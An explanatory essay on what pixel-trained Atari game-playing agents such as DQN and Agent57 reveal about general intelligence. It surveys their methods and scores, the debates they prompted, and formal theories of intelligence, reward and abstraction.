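# What game-playing systems that learn from images show about general intelligence, and what they leave out

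## How a system learns to play from pixels, and why people disagreed about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well it is doing, and adjusts itself to increase the total it receives over time. In 2013 researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google acquired a year later, used this method to train programs to play video games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The programs received the screen images and the score, but not the rules. By 2015 a newer version could match or approach a professional games tester on more than half of a set of 49 games.

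Pixel-trained agents learn which actions to take from screen images and a reward signal. Since the first results, people have disagreed about whether these agents are a step toward general intelligence, which here means the ability to learn and perform well across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks (formal definitions differ). Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people using the word "general" to mean different things.

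### The games

The games came packaged in the Arcade Learning Environment, software that connects a learning program to an Atari emulator. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, wanted to measure general competency, meaning the ability to do well at many tasks without tailoring for each one. For a fair test, they said, the tasks should be varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent situations met in practice, and created by an independent party, so that researchers could not build tests to suit their own methods. Atari games fit these conditions fairly well, since companies had made over 500 of them, in many genres, to entertain people.

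Atari games are also tiny, with 2 to 4 kilobytes of code on a cartridge. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and the joystick allows 18 distinct actions. The software gives every game the same interface. It sends out a screen, accepts an action, and returns a reward, usually the change in score since the last frame.

Bellemare and colleagues also proposed that designers tune their method on five games and then run it on fifty others, ideally once, so that they couldn't adjust it to the test games. One of their own methods, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five tuning games and much worse on the rest. But the agents still practised on every test game for 5,000 episodes (an episode is one play of the game) before anyone measured them. A good result on the fifty games is therefore evidence that the method works beyond the games it was tuned on,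 but not that an agent can play a game it hasn't practised.

### From four frames to a move

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described the first version of DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) program. Any game-playing agent needs a policy, a rule that maps its input to an action. DQN gets its policy indirectly, by learning a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from taking a given action in a given situation. It then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.

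DQN's input is a stack of four recent frames, converted to grey and reduced to 84 by 84 pixels. It uses several frames because a still image of a ball does not show which way the ball is moving. The first layer is convolutional, which means that it slides small filters across the image, in this case 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so a filter that responds to a ball in one corner also responds to it in the others. A second layer applies 32 smaller filters to the output of the first, and a further layer of 256 units combines the results. Training sets the filters' weights, so nobody has to specify what they should detect. The network outputs an estimated value for each action the game allows, of which there are between 4 and 18, depending on the game.

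At the start these estimates are random. The program corrects them with a rule called Q-learning, which in its simplest form is:

```
Q(s, a)  ←  Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]
```

Here s is the current stack of frames, a is the action taken, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next stack. The "max" takes the highest value among the actions a′ available next. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and α (alpha) sets the size of the correction. The target, r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus a discounted estimate of the best that can follow. The bracket is the difference between the target and the old estimate.

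In Breakout, a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the estimate for moving left is 2.0. The agent moves left, the ball breaks a brick, and the reward is 1. On the next screen, the network's values are 1.5 for left, 2.5 for right and 2.0 for staying put. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25, which is 1.25 above the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125, to 2.125.

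If left is the highest-valued action on that screen, the value of the screen before it also rises the next time the program updates it. No reward arrived there, but its target is now 0.9 × 2.125, or about 1.91, instead of 1.8. Repeated millions of times, such updates carry the value of a reward back to the moves that led to it.

A program could in principle keep these values in a table with a row for every history of screens. Mnih and colleagues call this totally impractical, since nothing learned in one row would carry over to another. DQN instead adjusts its network's weights a little at a time to reduce the squared difference between the network's output and the target. What DQN learns in one situation carries over to others only because the same weights produce the values for every screen, so a correction for one screen also shifts the values of similar screens.

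Two further techniques keep training from failing. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order can swing from one way of playing to another. The program therefore stores its most recent million frames of experience and trains on small random samples of them, a technique known as experience replay. It also has to try actions whose value it has not yet learned. At first every action is random, and the random share falls to 10% over the first million frames.

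DQN is model-free, meaning it chooses actions from stored values without predicting the next screen. A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their results with a world model, an internal predictor of how the environment will respond. DQN's values can still reflect what is about to happen. In the submarine game Seaquest, Mnih and colleagues plotted the network's value estimate over 30 frames. It jumped when an enemy appeared, peaked as a torpedo was about to hit, and fell back once the enemy was gone.

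### What was general and what was not

The 2013 experiments used the same architecture, learning rule and settings for all seven games, with one exception. The agent normally received and acted on every fourth frame, but the lasers in Space Invaders blink at a rate that made them invisible at that interval, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. In 2015 DeepMind extended the test to 49 games. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) reported in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN worked on all of them with the same architecture and settings, given only the pixels, the available actions and the score.

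DeepMind trained a separate set of network weights for each game. Choi reported in *Google AI Learns Classic Arcade Games From Scratch* that training took about two weeks per game on a single desktop computer. The network that played Breakout had never received a frame of Pong, and its skill at Breakout gave the program no head start at Pong. Phrases such as "a single agent" in the literature of the time refer to one training procedure, which DeepMind ran separately for each of 49 games.

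The method included human decisions that suit Atari games in particular, though none encodes the rules of any one game. Mnih and colleagues chose the cropping, the four-frame memory and the frame-skipping. Because scores differ so much in scale between games, they also clipped rewards during training, counting every gain as 1 and every loss as −1. They acknowledged that this prevents the agent from distinguishing a small reward from a large one.

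### The scores, up to Agent57

To compare games with different scoring, Kumaran and Hassabis put random play at 0% and a human player at 100%:

```
100 × (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)
```

The table applies this formula to the average scores in the 2013 paper. The human score is an expert player's median after about two hours on each game.

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | DQN as % of human |
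|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

The spread matters more than any average. DQN beat the human by a wide margin where quick reactions bring quick rewards. It did badly in the last three games of the table, which Mnih and colleagues thought harder because they require a strategy that extends over long stretches of time. (They described Beam Rider as close to human performance, which is generous for 53%.)

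The 2015 results follow the same pattern on a larger scale. DQN did better than earlier learning methods on 43 of the 49 games. It reached more than 75% of the professional tester's score on 29 games, which was DeepMind's threshold for calling it comparable to a human, and fell short of that on the other 20. Mnih explained the shortfall to Choi by saying that the system learned "essentially by pressing keys randomly" and working out when this led to high scores. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of correct actions before the first point, random key-pressing almost never earns a point for the system to learn from.

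Closing that gap took five more years. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first deep reinforcement-learning agent to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set. Agent57 adds a novelty bonus to the reward from the game, so it is rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens even when the score doesn't change. It trains 32 policies that differ in how heavily they weigh novelty and how strongly they discount future rewards. A separate component favours whichever policy has recently earned the best game scores.

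The discount γ mattered a great deal in Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a five-second penalty for each missed gate. With γ at 0.99, a reward 1,000 decisions away counts for about 0.00004 of its full value, so missing an early gate has almost no effect on what the agent learns. With γ at 0.9999, the top of Agent57's range, the same reward counts for about 0.9 of its full value. Using that setting on every game made an earlier agent very unstable, so choosing the discount separately for each game was a large part of the gain.

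Agent57 eventually passed the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed 51 within its first 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, which is about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames per second. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues note that the benchmark may underestimate what people can do, and that all algorithms at the time remained far from the best possible score on some games. They cared about the worst games because a high average can hide failures. MuZero, a model-based DeepMind agent, had a higher average than Agent57, helped by scores such as 27,469% of the human benchmark in Beam Rider, but it did no better than random play in Venture.

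The amount of practice needed has since fallen. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) compares Agent57 with a newer agent, MEME. In the game Alien, Agent57 scored about 3,100 points after one billion frames and about 252,900 after 90 billion, which suggests how much its skill depended on the volume of practice. MEME scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, and in Bowling it scored higher at that point than Agent57 did after 90 billion.

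Agent57 was still a method for training a separate player for each game. MIT Technology Review observed at the time that it "cannot learn to play 57 games at once" and must retrain for each new game.

### The dispute as people first stated it

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told Choi in 2015 that DQN was the first "single general-learning system" to learn a wide range of challenging tasks directly from experience and perform at or above human level. He contrasted it with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Deep Blue learned nothing itself and executed chess knowledge supplied by programmers and grandmasters, whereas DQN's designers did not need to know how to win. Kumaran and Hassabis called DQN the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" of its kind and hoped for uses from trip planning to climate science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, another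 of its creators, went further and told Choi that the system could generalise to any sequential decision problem. Nobody at DeepMind was announcing human-level AI, however, and in the same article Hassabis put any technology worth worrying about "many many decades away".

Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher on artificial general intelligence, responded within days in *Google DeepMind’s new Video Game AI* (2015). He called the work good solid deep reinforcement learning, but argued that simple video games are a very constrained domain, where a system can ignore a great deal that it would have to attend to in the ordinary world. He anticipated the reply that DeepMind had not tuned DQN to any particular game, and answered that a system can still be tuned to games of that type. To convince him, a system would have to master an unfamiliar kind of task, and not merely another game of the type that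 people had already set it up to play.

The details of DQN support his point about tuning. Clipped rewards and a memory of four frames are choices about Atari games as a class, and the five-and-fifty split doesn't guard against this, because all the games run on the same console. His case is weaker if he meant that nothing general had happened. Before DQN, learning from images usually relied on features that people designed by hand. DQN learned its features in training, and that change is not specific to Atari. But the method still had to be tested elsewhere to show that it worked there, and in 2015 the published evidence consisted of 49 Atari games.

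The argument resumed a year later over a different system, DeepMind's AlphaGo. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, by five games to none. AlphaGo worked from board positions rather than pixels and combined neural networks with a search through possible moves. According to Quanta Magazine, it began by finding patterns in 150,000 games between good human players. DeepMind nonetheless placed the two systems in one line of work, and *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) lists the Atari results among the milestones that led to the Go system.

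Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought the win had alarming implications. He inferred from a neural method's sudden jump in performance that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that current algorithms were "touching on keystone, foundational aspects of it", though he did not say that deep learning alone would produce human-level AI. Participants in *How big a deal is this?*, a 2016 discussion on the forum LessWrong, quoted his view and disputed it.

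The first critic replied that when programs beat professionals at checkers and chess, one could have made the same argument about searching through large numbers of moves, and that search did not turn out to be the foundation of intelligence. The critic added that board games are a small part of what people do, and that people learn from single examples, from weak guidance and in changing conditions, none of which neural networks of the time could do without heavy engineering for each task. A defender of Yudkowsky's view answered that the brain uses much the same circuitry for vision as for the rest of thought, so a method that is superhuman at both vision and Go should extend to nearly everything. The critic replied that a laptop also runs spreadsheets and games on the same circuitry, and that this tells us little about how either program works. Others took a middle position, that networks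 could now learn any well-specified task given enough data. The argument then moved to how often enough data exists, and one participant asked whether figures from the 1950s are any use for modelling today's American economy.

The parallel with chess is weak in one respect, which Hassabis had pointed out. People wrote Deep Blue's chess knowledge by hand, and it was useless for anything else, whereas DQN and AlphaGo both acquired most of their skill by adjusting networks of a common type. There was therefore more reason in 2016 than in 1997 to expect the methods to work on other problems, though both sides were guessing about how widely they would apply. Commentators also disagreed about how new the methods were. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* found no genuinely novel insights in AlphaGo's algorithms, while Quanta Magazine wrote that its developers had captured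 something very like a player's intuitive sense of a position.

Hassabis and Goertzel disagree less than it first seems, and so do the people who argued about AlphaGo. They were answering different questions, and it helps to separate three of them.

- *Is the learning method general?* Can the same recipe, with little or no adjustment, produce a competent agent for many tasks? For Atari games the answer was largely yes by 2015 and entirely yes by 2020, if the human benchmark is the standard. Goertzel's doubt was about everything that is not an Atari game.
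- *Is the trained agent general?* Can the network that comes out of training cope with a task on which it did not train? The scores of DQN and Agent57 have no bearing on this, since every network trained on the game it was tested on.
- *Which parts of intelligence are absent?* An agent might score well without abilities that people bring to the same game, such as knowing what the objects are, or knowing which of them it controls. A high score does not settle whether those abilities are present.

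### One moment in Breakout

Discussing the third question requires some terms, which a single moment in Breakout can illustrate. The ball is falling to the left of the paddle, so the correct move is to go left.

Many different images fit that description. One may have a brick missing in the top right corner, and another may show a different score. A network that gives all these images the same internal representation, because their differences do not matter to the task, has formed a visual abstraction. DQN could hardly score 168 points without some of this, because it has to choose the same sensible action across many variants of an image.

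Structural abstraction is more demanding because it requires an agent to represent objects, relations and rules in a form it can reuse in a task that looks different. In Breakout, that would include representing the ball and the paddle as separate objects, and the rule that the ball rebounds from any solid surface it hits. A player who knows this rule can apply it when the paddle sits higher on the screen, or in Pong, where the paddles are at the sides. Kumaran and Hassabis open their account by saying that people pick up Breakout quickly because they already know how to bounce a ball off a wall. DQN starts without that knowledge, and its score doesn't show whether it has acquired it by the end of training.

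A self-model is a representation of the agent itself (what it controls, what it can do and what its goal is) that the agent uses to choose actions. In Breakout, it might include the fact that the joystick moves the paddle and not the ball, and how far the paddle can travel before the ball lands. DQN's training doesn't require a self-model. The update rule only trains the network to estimate the value of each action, such as "left", for a given screen, and those estimates can be accurate without any part of the network representing the paddle as the thing the agent controls.

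It is hard to tell from DQN's best-known strategy in Breakout whether it understands the game or has only learned which moves lead to reward. After enough training, it digs a tunnel through one end of the wall, so that the ball slips behind the bricks and knocks them out from above. Kumaran and Hassabis call such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted", and a person who did the same would probably be reasoning about walls and rebounds. A simpler explanation is that the ball occasionally gets behind the wall by accident in early play, and a burst of reward follows. The update rule then passes the value of that reward back, one screen at a time, to screens on which a channel at the side is nearly open, and the agent comes to prefer moves that lead to such screens. If so, DQN needs no idea of a tunnel. Both explanations predict the same score on the ordinary game, so researchers began to alter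 games after training and measure what the agents did.

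## What theory says about reward, generality and abstraction

Altering a game shows how an agent responds when its surroundings change. Judging what that means for general intelligence also requires a definition of general intelligence and some idea of what learning from reward should produce. Theorists have offered both. The two best-known formal definitions differ greatly in how much a high game score counts toward intelligence, but a network that can play only Breakout would rate low under either.

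### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that takes in actions and sends back observations and a reward, so Breakout is one, and so is a game of guessing coin tosses. Their measure, written Υ (upsilon), adds up the agent's results in every environment that a computer could simulate:

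```
Υ(π)  =  Σ  2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)        summed over all computable environments μ
```

Here π is the agent, and V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't need a discount factor γ. Avoiding one is useful because an agent with a fixed discount looks only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead (100 steps at 0.99), and for any such horizon, some task needs a longer one. The Atari game Skiing needed a longer horizon than agents before Agent57 had.

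The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward people for using it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. An agent in an unknown environment faces the same problem, because many hypotheses fit what it has seen so far. The weights favour agents that try the simple ones first.

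To illustrate the measure, suppose there are only three environments, with invented complexities: a coin-guessing game (2 bits), a game that rewards the agent for alternating between two actions (3 bits), and a video game (6 bits). Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/64.

| Agent | Coin game | Alternating game | Video game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-game specialist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.053 |
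| Simple learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.302 |
| Simple learner that also masters the video game | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.316 |

The specialist's total is 0.1/4 + 0.1/8 + 1/64, or about 0.053. The simple learner scores almost six times as much even though it is very bad at the video game, and mastering that game would barely raise its total. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a program that keeps a table of which rewards followed which actions. That program 90% of the time takes the action that looks best, and otherwise acts at random.

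By this measure, mastering one Atari game counts for almost nothing in itself, because a real video game would weigh far less than 1/64. An Atari cartridge holds at least 2 kilobytes, or about 16,000 bits. Even if the shortest description of a game and its console were only a tenth that long, the game's weight would be a decimal with almost 500 zeros after the point.

DQN would score higher on the measure if the "agent" is the whole training program and not the network it produces. A network that has finished training on Breakout is a specialist like Deep Blue. The training program starts from nothing and learns from whatever reward it receives, so it would collect some reward in many simple environments. The formula suits the program better because it scores an agent from its first action onwards, including while it is learning.

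There are two standing complaints about Υ. The first is that no algorithm can compute K exactly, which makes a practical test hard to build, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The second concerns the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Much of the simple learner's lead over the specialist comes from the weights. If the three toy environments counted equally, it would lead by 0.57 to 0.40 instead of by nearly six to one.

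### Games as a sample of environments

Nobody can test an agent in every computable environment, but one could test it in a sample. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed drawing the sample from games. A game's score provides a ready-made reward. Designers build games so that beginners can make some progress and experts can still improve, so a test can distinguish among weak agents as well as among strong ones. Many games run much faster than real time, and together, games exercise almost every human cognitive skill.

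To make the measure computable, Schaul and colleagues replaced K with the length of a game's description in a special-purpose language, plus the logarithm of the game's running time. A program would then generate games at random, with short descriptions more likely, and average the agent's scores. The estimate improves with every game added. Each test has a learning phase followed by an evaluation phase, and only rewards from the evaluation phase count. The agent decides when to switch, so it can experiment freely at first without lowering its score.

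Schaul and colleagues also addressed the objection that simple games should count for less because they need less intelligence. They replied that complex games are far more numerous, so their combined weight is still substantial, and that people would doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who couldn't tie his shoes. Trivial games do little harm in any case, because a game that every agent can win has no effect on their ranking.

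The 57 Atari games are not a sample of this kind, because everyone knows in advance which games they are. In *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, Togelius (2016) gave an example of what can go wrong, drawn from running competitions for game-playing programs. In the early years of a car-racing contest, the leading entries used evolutionary algorithms to train a neural network to keep the car on the track. Later, most of the best entries did this with simple hand-written rules and used learning only to memorise the shape of the track. The driving got better every year, but Togelius thought researchers learned very little about intelligence in general from the improvement.

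Togelius called the Arcade Learning Environment an excellent benchmark but said its key limitation is that researchers can train on each game and tune their whole system to the known set. He and his colleagues therefore set up a competition in which programs play ten games that only the organisers have seen. About 60 other games were available for practice when he wrote. Keeping the test games secret goes further than Bellemare's split of five games for tuning and fifty for testing, which still let agents practise on the test games.

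### Skill divided by what it cost

For François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, practice is the heart of the matter. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The formula is long, but he summarises what each task adds to a system's intelligence like this:

```
skill × generalization difficulty  /  (priors + experience)
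```

The measure then averages these contributions over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks people care about. Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before training. Experience is the relevant information available to it in training. Generalization difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far a good solution to the test must differ from the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training.

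Chollet measures experience by how much an ideal learner could have gained from the data at each step, given what the system already knows, rather than by hours of play. Suppose that a good solution to some game takes 100 bits to write down, that two learners start with none of it, and that each episode of play reveals 10 of the missing bits. The fast learner absorbs all 10 each time, so it finishes after 10 episodes with 100 bits of experience, which is 1 after dividing by the length of the solution. The slow learner absorbs only one bit per episode and needs 100 episodes. Nearly all of those episodes contained 10 bits it still lacked, so its experience comes to 955 bits, or 9.55. If both end up with a skill of 1 and the generalization difficulty is 0.5, the fast learner's contribution is 0.5 and the slow learner's is about 0.05. By this measure, the fast learner is almost ten times as intelligent,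 even though both play equally well.

Another reason Chollet distrusted skill that comes from heavy practice is that a program can acquire it by memorizing. Such a program stores every situation it has met, along with a good action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice, he argued, it can "solve" any video game without learning anything that helps with a different game. He thought the neural networks of the time were much closer to this lookup table than their scores suggested. His main example was OpenAI Five, a system that beat top human players at the team game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

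Agent57's 78 billion frames of Skiing would count heavily against it under this measure. So would the standard Atari test's use of the same game for training and testing. A program that did perfectly in training needs little or no change to do well in the test, so the generalization difficulty is close to zero. Generalization difficulty multiplies everything else in the numerator, so a score on the practised game earns almost no credit, however quickly the agent reached it.

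Chollet's other main point is that the training procedure is the intelligent system, and the network it produces is a "skill program". He wrote that a finished program that only encodes the results of someone's thinking is no more intelligent than the ink and paper that record a proof. This matches the distinction between a general learning method and a general trained agent, and it implies that DQN's network for Breakout is the wrong thing to examine for intelligence.

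Chollet did not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. The formula also depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute exactly than Υ. Comparison with people is awkward too, because a person who picks up Breakout in a few minutes has used a great deal of prior knowledge about objects and motion, which must also be counted in the denominator. Chollet responded by designing tests that rely only on knowledge people have from birth or soon after, such as the idea that objects persist, and by giving machines the same starting point. That approach led to the ARC series of puzzles, the latest of which, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games.

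### Whether reward is enough

Both definitions rate an agent by its results, but neither explains where intelligence comes from. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind, hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward.

1. A reward that adds up over time can represent a wide variety of goals.
2. The natural world is so complex that an agent can't collect much reward in it without many different abilities. To avoid hunger, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff about the hiding places so that rivals don't steal them.
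3. Behaviour that maximises reward in such a world must therefore exhibit those abilities, even though nobody rewarded any of them separately.
4. The choice of reward matters little. An agent that received one point for every round pebble it collected might eventually need to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and found a company.
5. A sufficiently powerful agent that learns by trial and error will, in practice, come to behave in this way.

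Silver and colleagues call the last claim, the one that leads to artificial general intelligence, a conjecture. Their evidence comes largely from games. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, received a reward only for the final result of each game, yet it developed strong openings, endgames and a sense of when to play safe. They write that Atari agents learned aspects of object recognition, localisation, navigation and motor control, as each game demanded. They concede that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

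The hypothesis predicts general intelligence only where the environment demands it, so generality depends mostly on how rich the environment is. For Atari, this prediction is more modest than the hypothesis's reputation suggests. An agent in Breakout should acquire the abilities the game demands, such as tracking a ball, but almost none of the other abilities a squirrel has. If the hypothesis is true, an expert Breakout network is as narrow as it appears.

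TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) found the claim that reward is enough so vague as to be almost meaningless, and objected that its proponents kept repeating it instead of offering specific evidence. This criticism is partly fair, because for any ability an animal has, one can tell a story in which the ability helped it to obtain food or avoid danger. The story doesn't show that reward produced the ability, or that another learner with the same reward would acquire it. *Reward is not enough* (2022) similarly concluded that reward maximisation neither explains the observations nor helps as an intellectual framework.

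Other critics accept that reward drives intelligence but deny that a single number is enough to represent it. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that animals and people balance several objectives, and that adding these together loses something. Suppose an agent cares about food and safety and has three options. The first scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 for each. An animal that needs some of both would be right to choose the third, but an agent that maximises a weighted sum never will. If the weights add up to 1, the third option always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5.

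Vamplew and colleagues also argue that an agent that has only received one reward signal may cope with new situations, but has no basis for changing its behaviour when the reward changes significantly. If it had tracked several objectives separately, it could switch to a new combination of them almost at once. For example, a DQN agent trained to raise the score in Breakout has never had to learn how to leave as many bricks standing as possible. A person who knew the game could try that immediately.

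The premise that reward can represent any goal goes back to the "reward hypothesis" that Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, stated in 2004, according to *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides from McGill University. *Reward is not enough* cites a later result that some kinds of task have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current state. This limits the premise but does not defeat the argument, because Silver and colleagues need only some reward that leads to intelligence, not a reward for every goal.

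A more serious difficulty is how much experience an agent needs. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of sample efficiency, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails. Without such a guarantee, the claim that reward is enough is weak, since even Chollet's lookup table would maximise reward in any video game given unlimited practice. Montezuma's Revenge is a practical example, because random play almost never scores. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn from other signals, for instance by predicting its next observation, so long as this helps it to collect reward later. Researchers went on to do much the same, but the reply is also a concession that the score alone is often too little to learn from.

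### What competence at many goals requires

The hypothesis leaves open which abilities an environment demands. Jonathan Richens and colleagues gave part of the answer in 2025, when they proved that an agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices.

The theorem applies when the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, the agent sees the full state, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also accept goals as instructions, each a sequence such as "reach this state, then that one". For every goal up to some number of steps, the agent's chance of success must be within a fixed fraction of the best possible. An observer can then estimate the probability of each result of each action. The guaranteed limit on the error shrinks as the goals get longer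 and the agent gets closer to perfect.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with a probability the observer doesn't know. The observer asks the agent to press the button ten times and achieve one of two results, at most k openings or more than k. The agent's first move commits it to one of these, and a perfect agent picks the more likely one. If the true probability is 0.7, the chance of at most 6 openings is 0.35 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.62, so the agent switches its bet between k = 6 and k = 7. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 presses, the range narrows to a width of about 0.01. Repeating this for every state, action and result yields the whole model.

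Richens and colleagues also showed that the theorem does not apply to an agent that is competent only at single-step goals. We can infer from its choices which action is more likely to succeed, but not by how much. Going left is the best choice if it works 90% of the time and going right works 20%, and also if the figures are 60% and 50%. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with many different environments.

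DQN is not quite in that position, since its values include rewards many moves ahead. But it has only one goal, the score, and accepts no instructions, so nobody can offer it the series of bets the proof depends on. One common reason for expecting a world model, competence at many goals, is therefore absent, though the theorem doesn't show that DQN lacks such a model.

Where the theorem applies, an agent "contains a world model" in the sense that its choices, taken together, contain the information in such a model. The agent does not need a separate component that makes predictions, and it does not need to consult one before it acts. A very large table of good choices for every goal would satisfy the theorem. The model also does not have to single out the agent itself. Theories that place the agent inside its environment deal with that question.

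### Merging states and forming concepts

No agent could learn much about a world in which every screen was unique, so it has to treat some different screens as the same. Reinforcement-learning theory has an exact account of when this is safe. It describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and the discount γ. Two states s₁ and s₂ can be merged without any loss if, for every action a:

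```
R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)

P(next state is in group C | s₁, a) = P(next state is in group C | s₂, a)     for every merged group C
```

Bisimulation is a form of state abstraction that merges two states if they give the same reward and lead to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities.

In Breakout, two screens that differ only in the displayed score pass this test because the score display doesn't affect what happens next, while two screens that differ by one missing brick fail it, even if the right move at that moment is the same, because the ball may later fly through the gap. DQN's training is less strict because it only requires the network to estimate the value of each action correctly. The network can therefore merge two screens with different futures, as long as their values are equal. Merging them doesn't hurt the agent's score, but it can discard information the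 agent would need for another goal.

Konidaris (2019), in *On the necessity of abstraction*, argues that a generally intelligent agent must be able to build its own abstract descriptions of its tasks. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but its programmers gave it the board as an 8 by 8 grid of pieces, with a list of legal moves. A robot that learned chess from a camera would have to discover that grid, and rediscover it when the board had a different size or colour or was seen from another angle. It would need a quite different description to juggle or book a flight. Konidaris notes that computing the smallest description that preserves all the transitions between states is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently for large problems.

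By this standard DQN deserves more credit than AlphaZero, since it starts from pixels. It mastered many Atari games with one network design and learning algorithm, which Konidaris calls the most impressive result of its type for general AI. Each layer of a deep network transforms the output of the one before, and the choice of action depends only on the last layer, so training pushes the network towards a compact description that suits the task. He thinks this probably explains part of deep networks' success. He distinguishes this abstraction of states from abstraction of actions, in which an agent combines small movements into larger skills such as "open the cupboard". An Atari agent has at most 18 joystick actions, so the problem of abstracting actions hardly arises at the start.

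In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued more broadly that convolutional networks show how a mind that has met only particular triangles could form the idea of a triangle in general, which is neither equilateral nor scalene. Philosophers since Locke have asked how this is possible. The networks' filters detect combinations of features, and pooling layers keep the strongest response in each area while discarding its exact position. Over many layers, the representation becomes less sensitive to differences of position, angle or size that don't affect what the object is. Buckner calls this transformational abstraction, and it is a good account of how a network could achieve visual abstraction. It fits DQN less well than it fits networks that label photographs, because DQN's network has no pooling layers and playing Breakout requires knowing where the ball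 is.

Shanahan and Mitchell (2022) use a more demanding definition of abstraction in *Abstraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It involves seeing that two situations are alike in some respects, forming a concept that covers both, and using the concept to infer something new. A concept is more useful the further it applies beyond the experiences that produced it. They imagine a five-year-old, Josie, who has formed the concept of a journey from trips to nursery and the shops. When she has to fetch a ring from a distant castle in a computer game, she looks for a means of transport and considers using a unicorn.

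Bisimulation compares states within one task, under one set of actions, and requires their rewards and transitions to match. It can't express what Josie does, because a drive to nursery and a unicorn ride differ in both. They share a pattern of relations, with a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination, and recognising that pattern means ignoring most of what each situation contains. Similarly, a player can see that Breakout and Pong both involve bouncing a ball off a paddle, although no screen of one game is equivalent to any screen of the other.

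Shanahan and Mitchell illustrate the gap with other researchers' comparison of children aged six to ten and programs entered in the 2019 Animal-AI competition. The tasks took place in a simulated 3D arena, and the developers didn't know them in advance. In one task, a reward sat on a pillar too high to reach, and the player could knock it down by pushing a tall box into the pillar. None of the programs solved this task, but 42% of the children did. The children had seen no objects on pillars in their tutorial, but they had years of experience with things out of reach, whereas the programs knew only a sparse virtual world. The result shows how much people can carry over from earlier experience, but it leaves open whether a program with equally rich experience would succeed. Shanahan and Mitchell see no barrier in principle to reinforcement-learning agents that abstract in this way.

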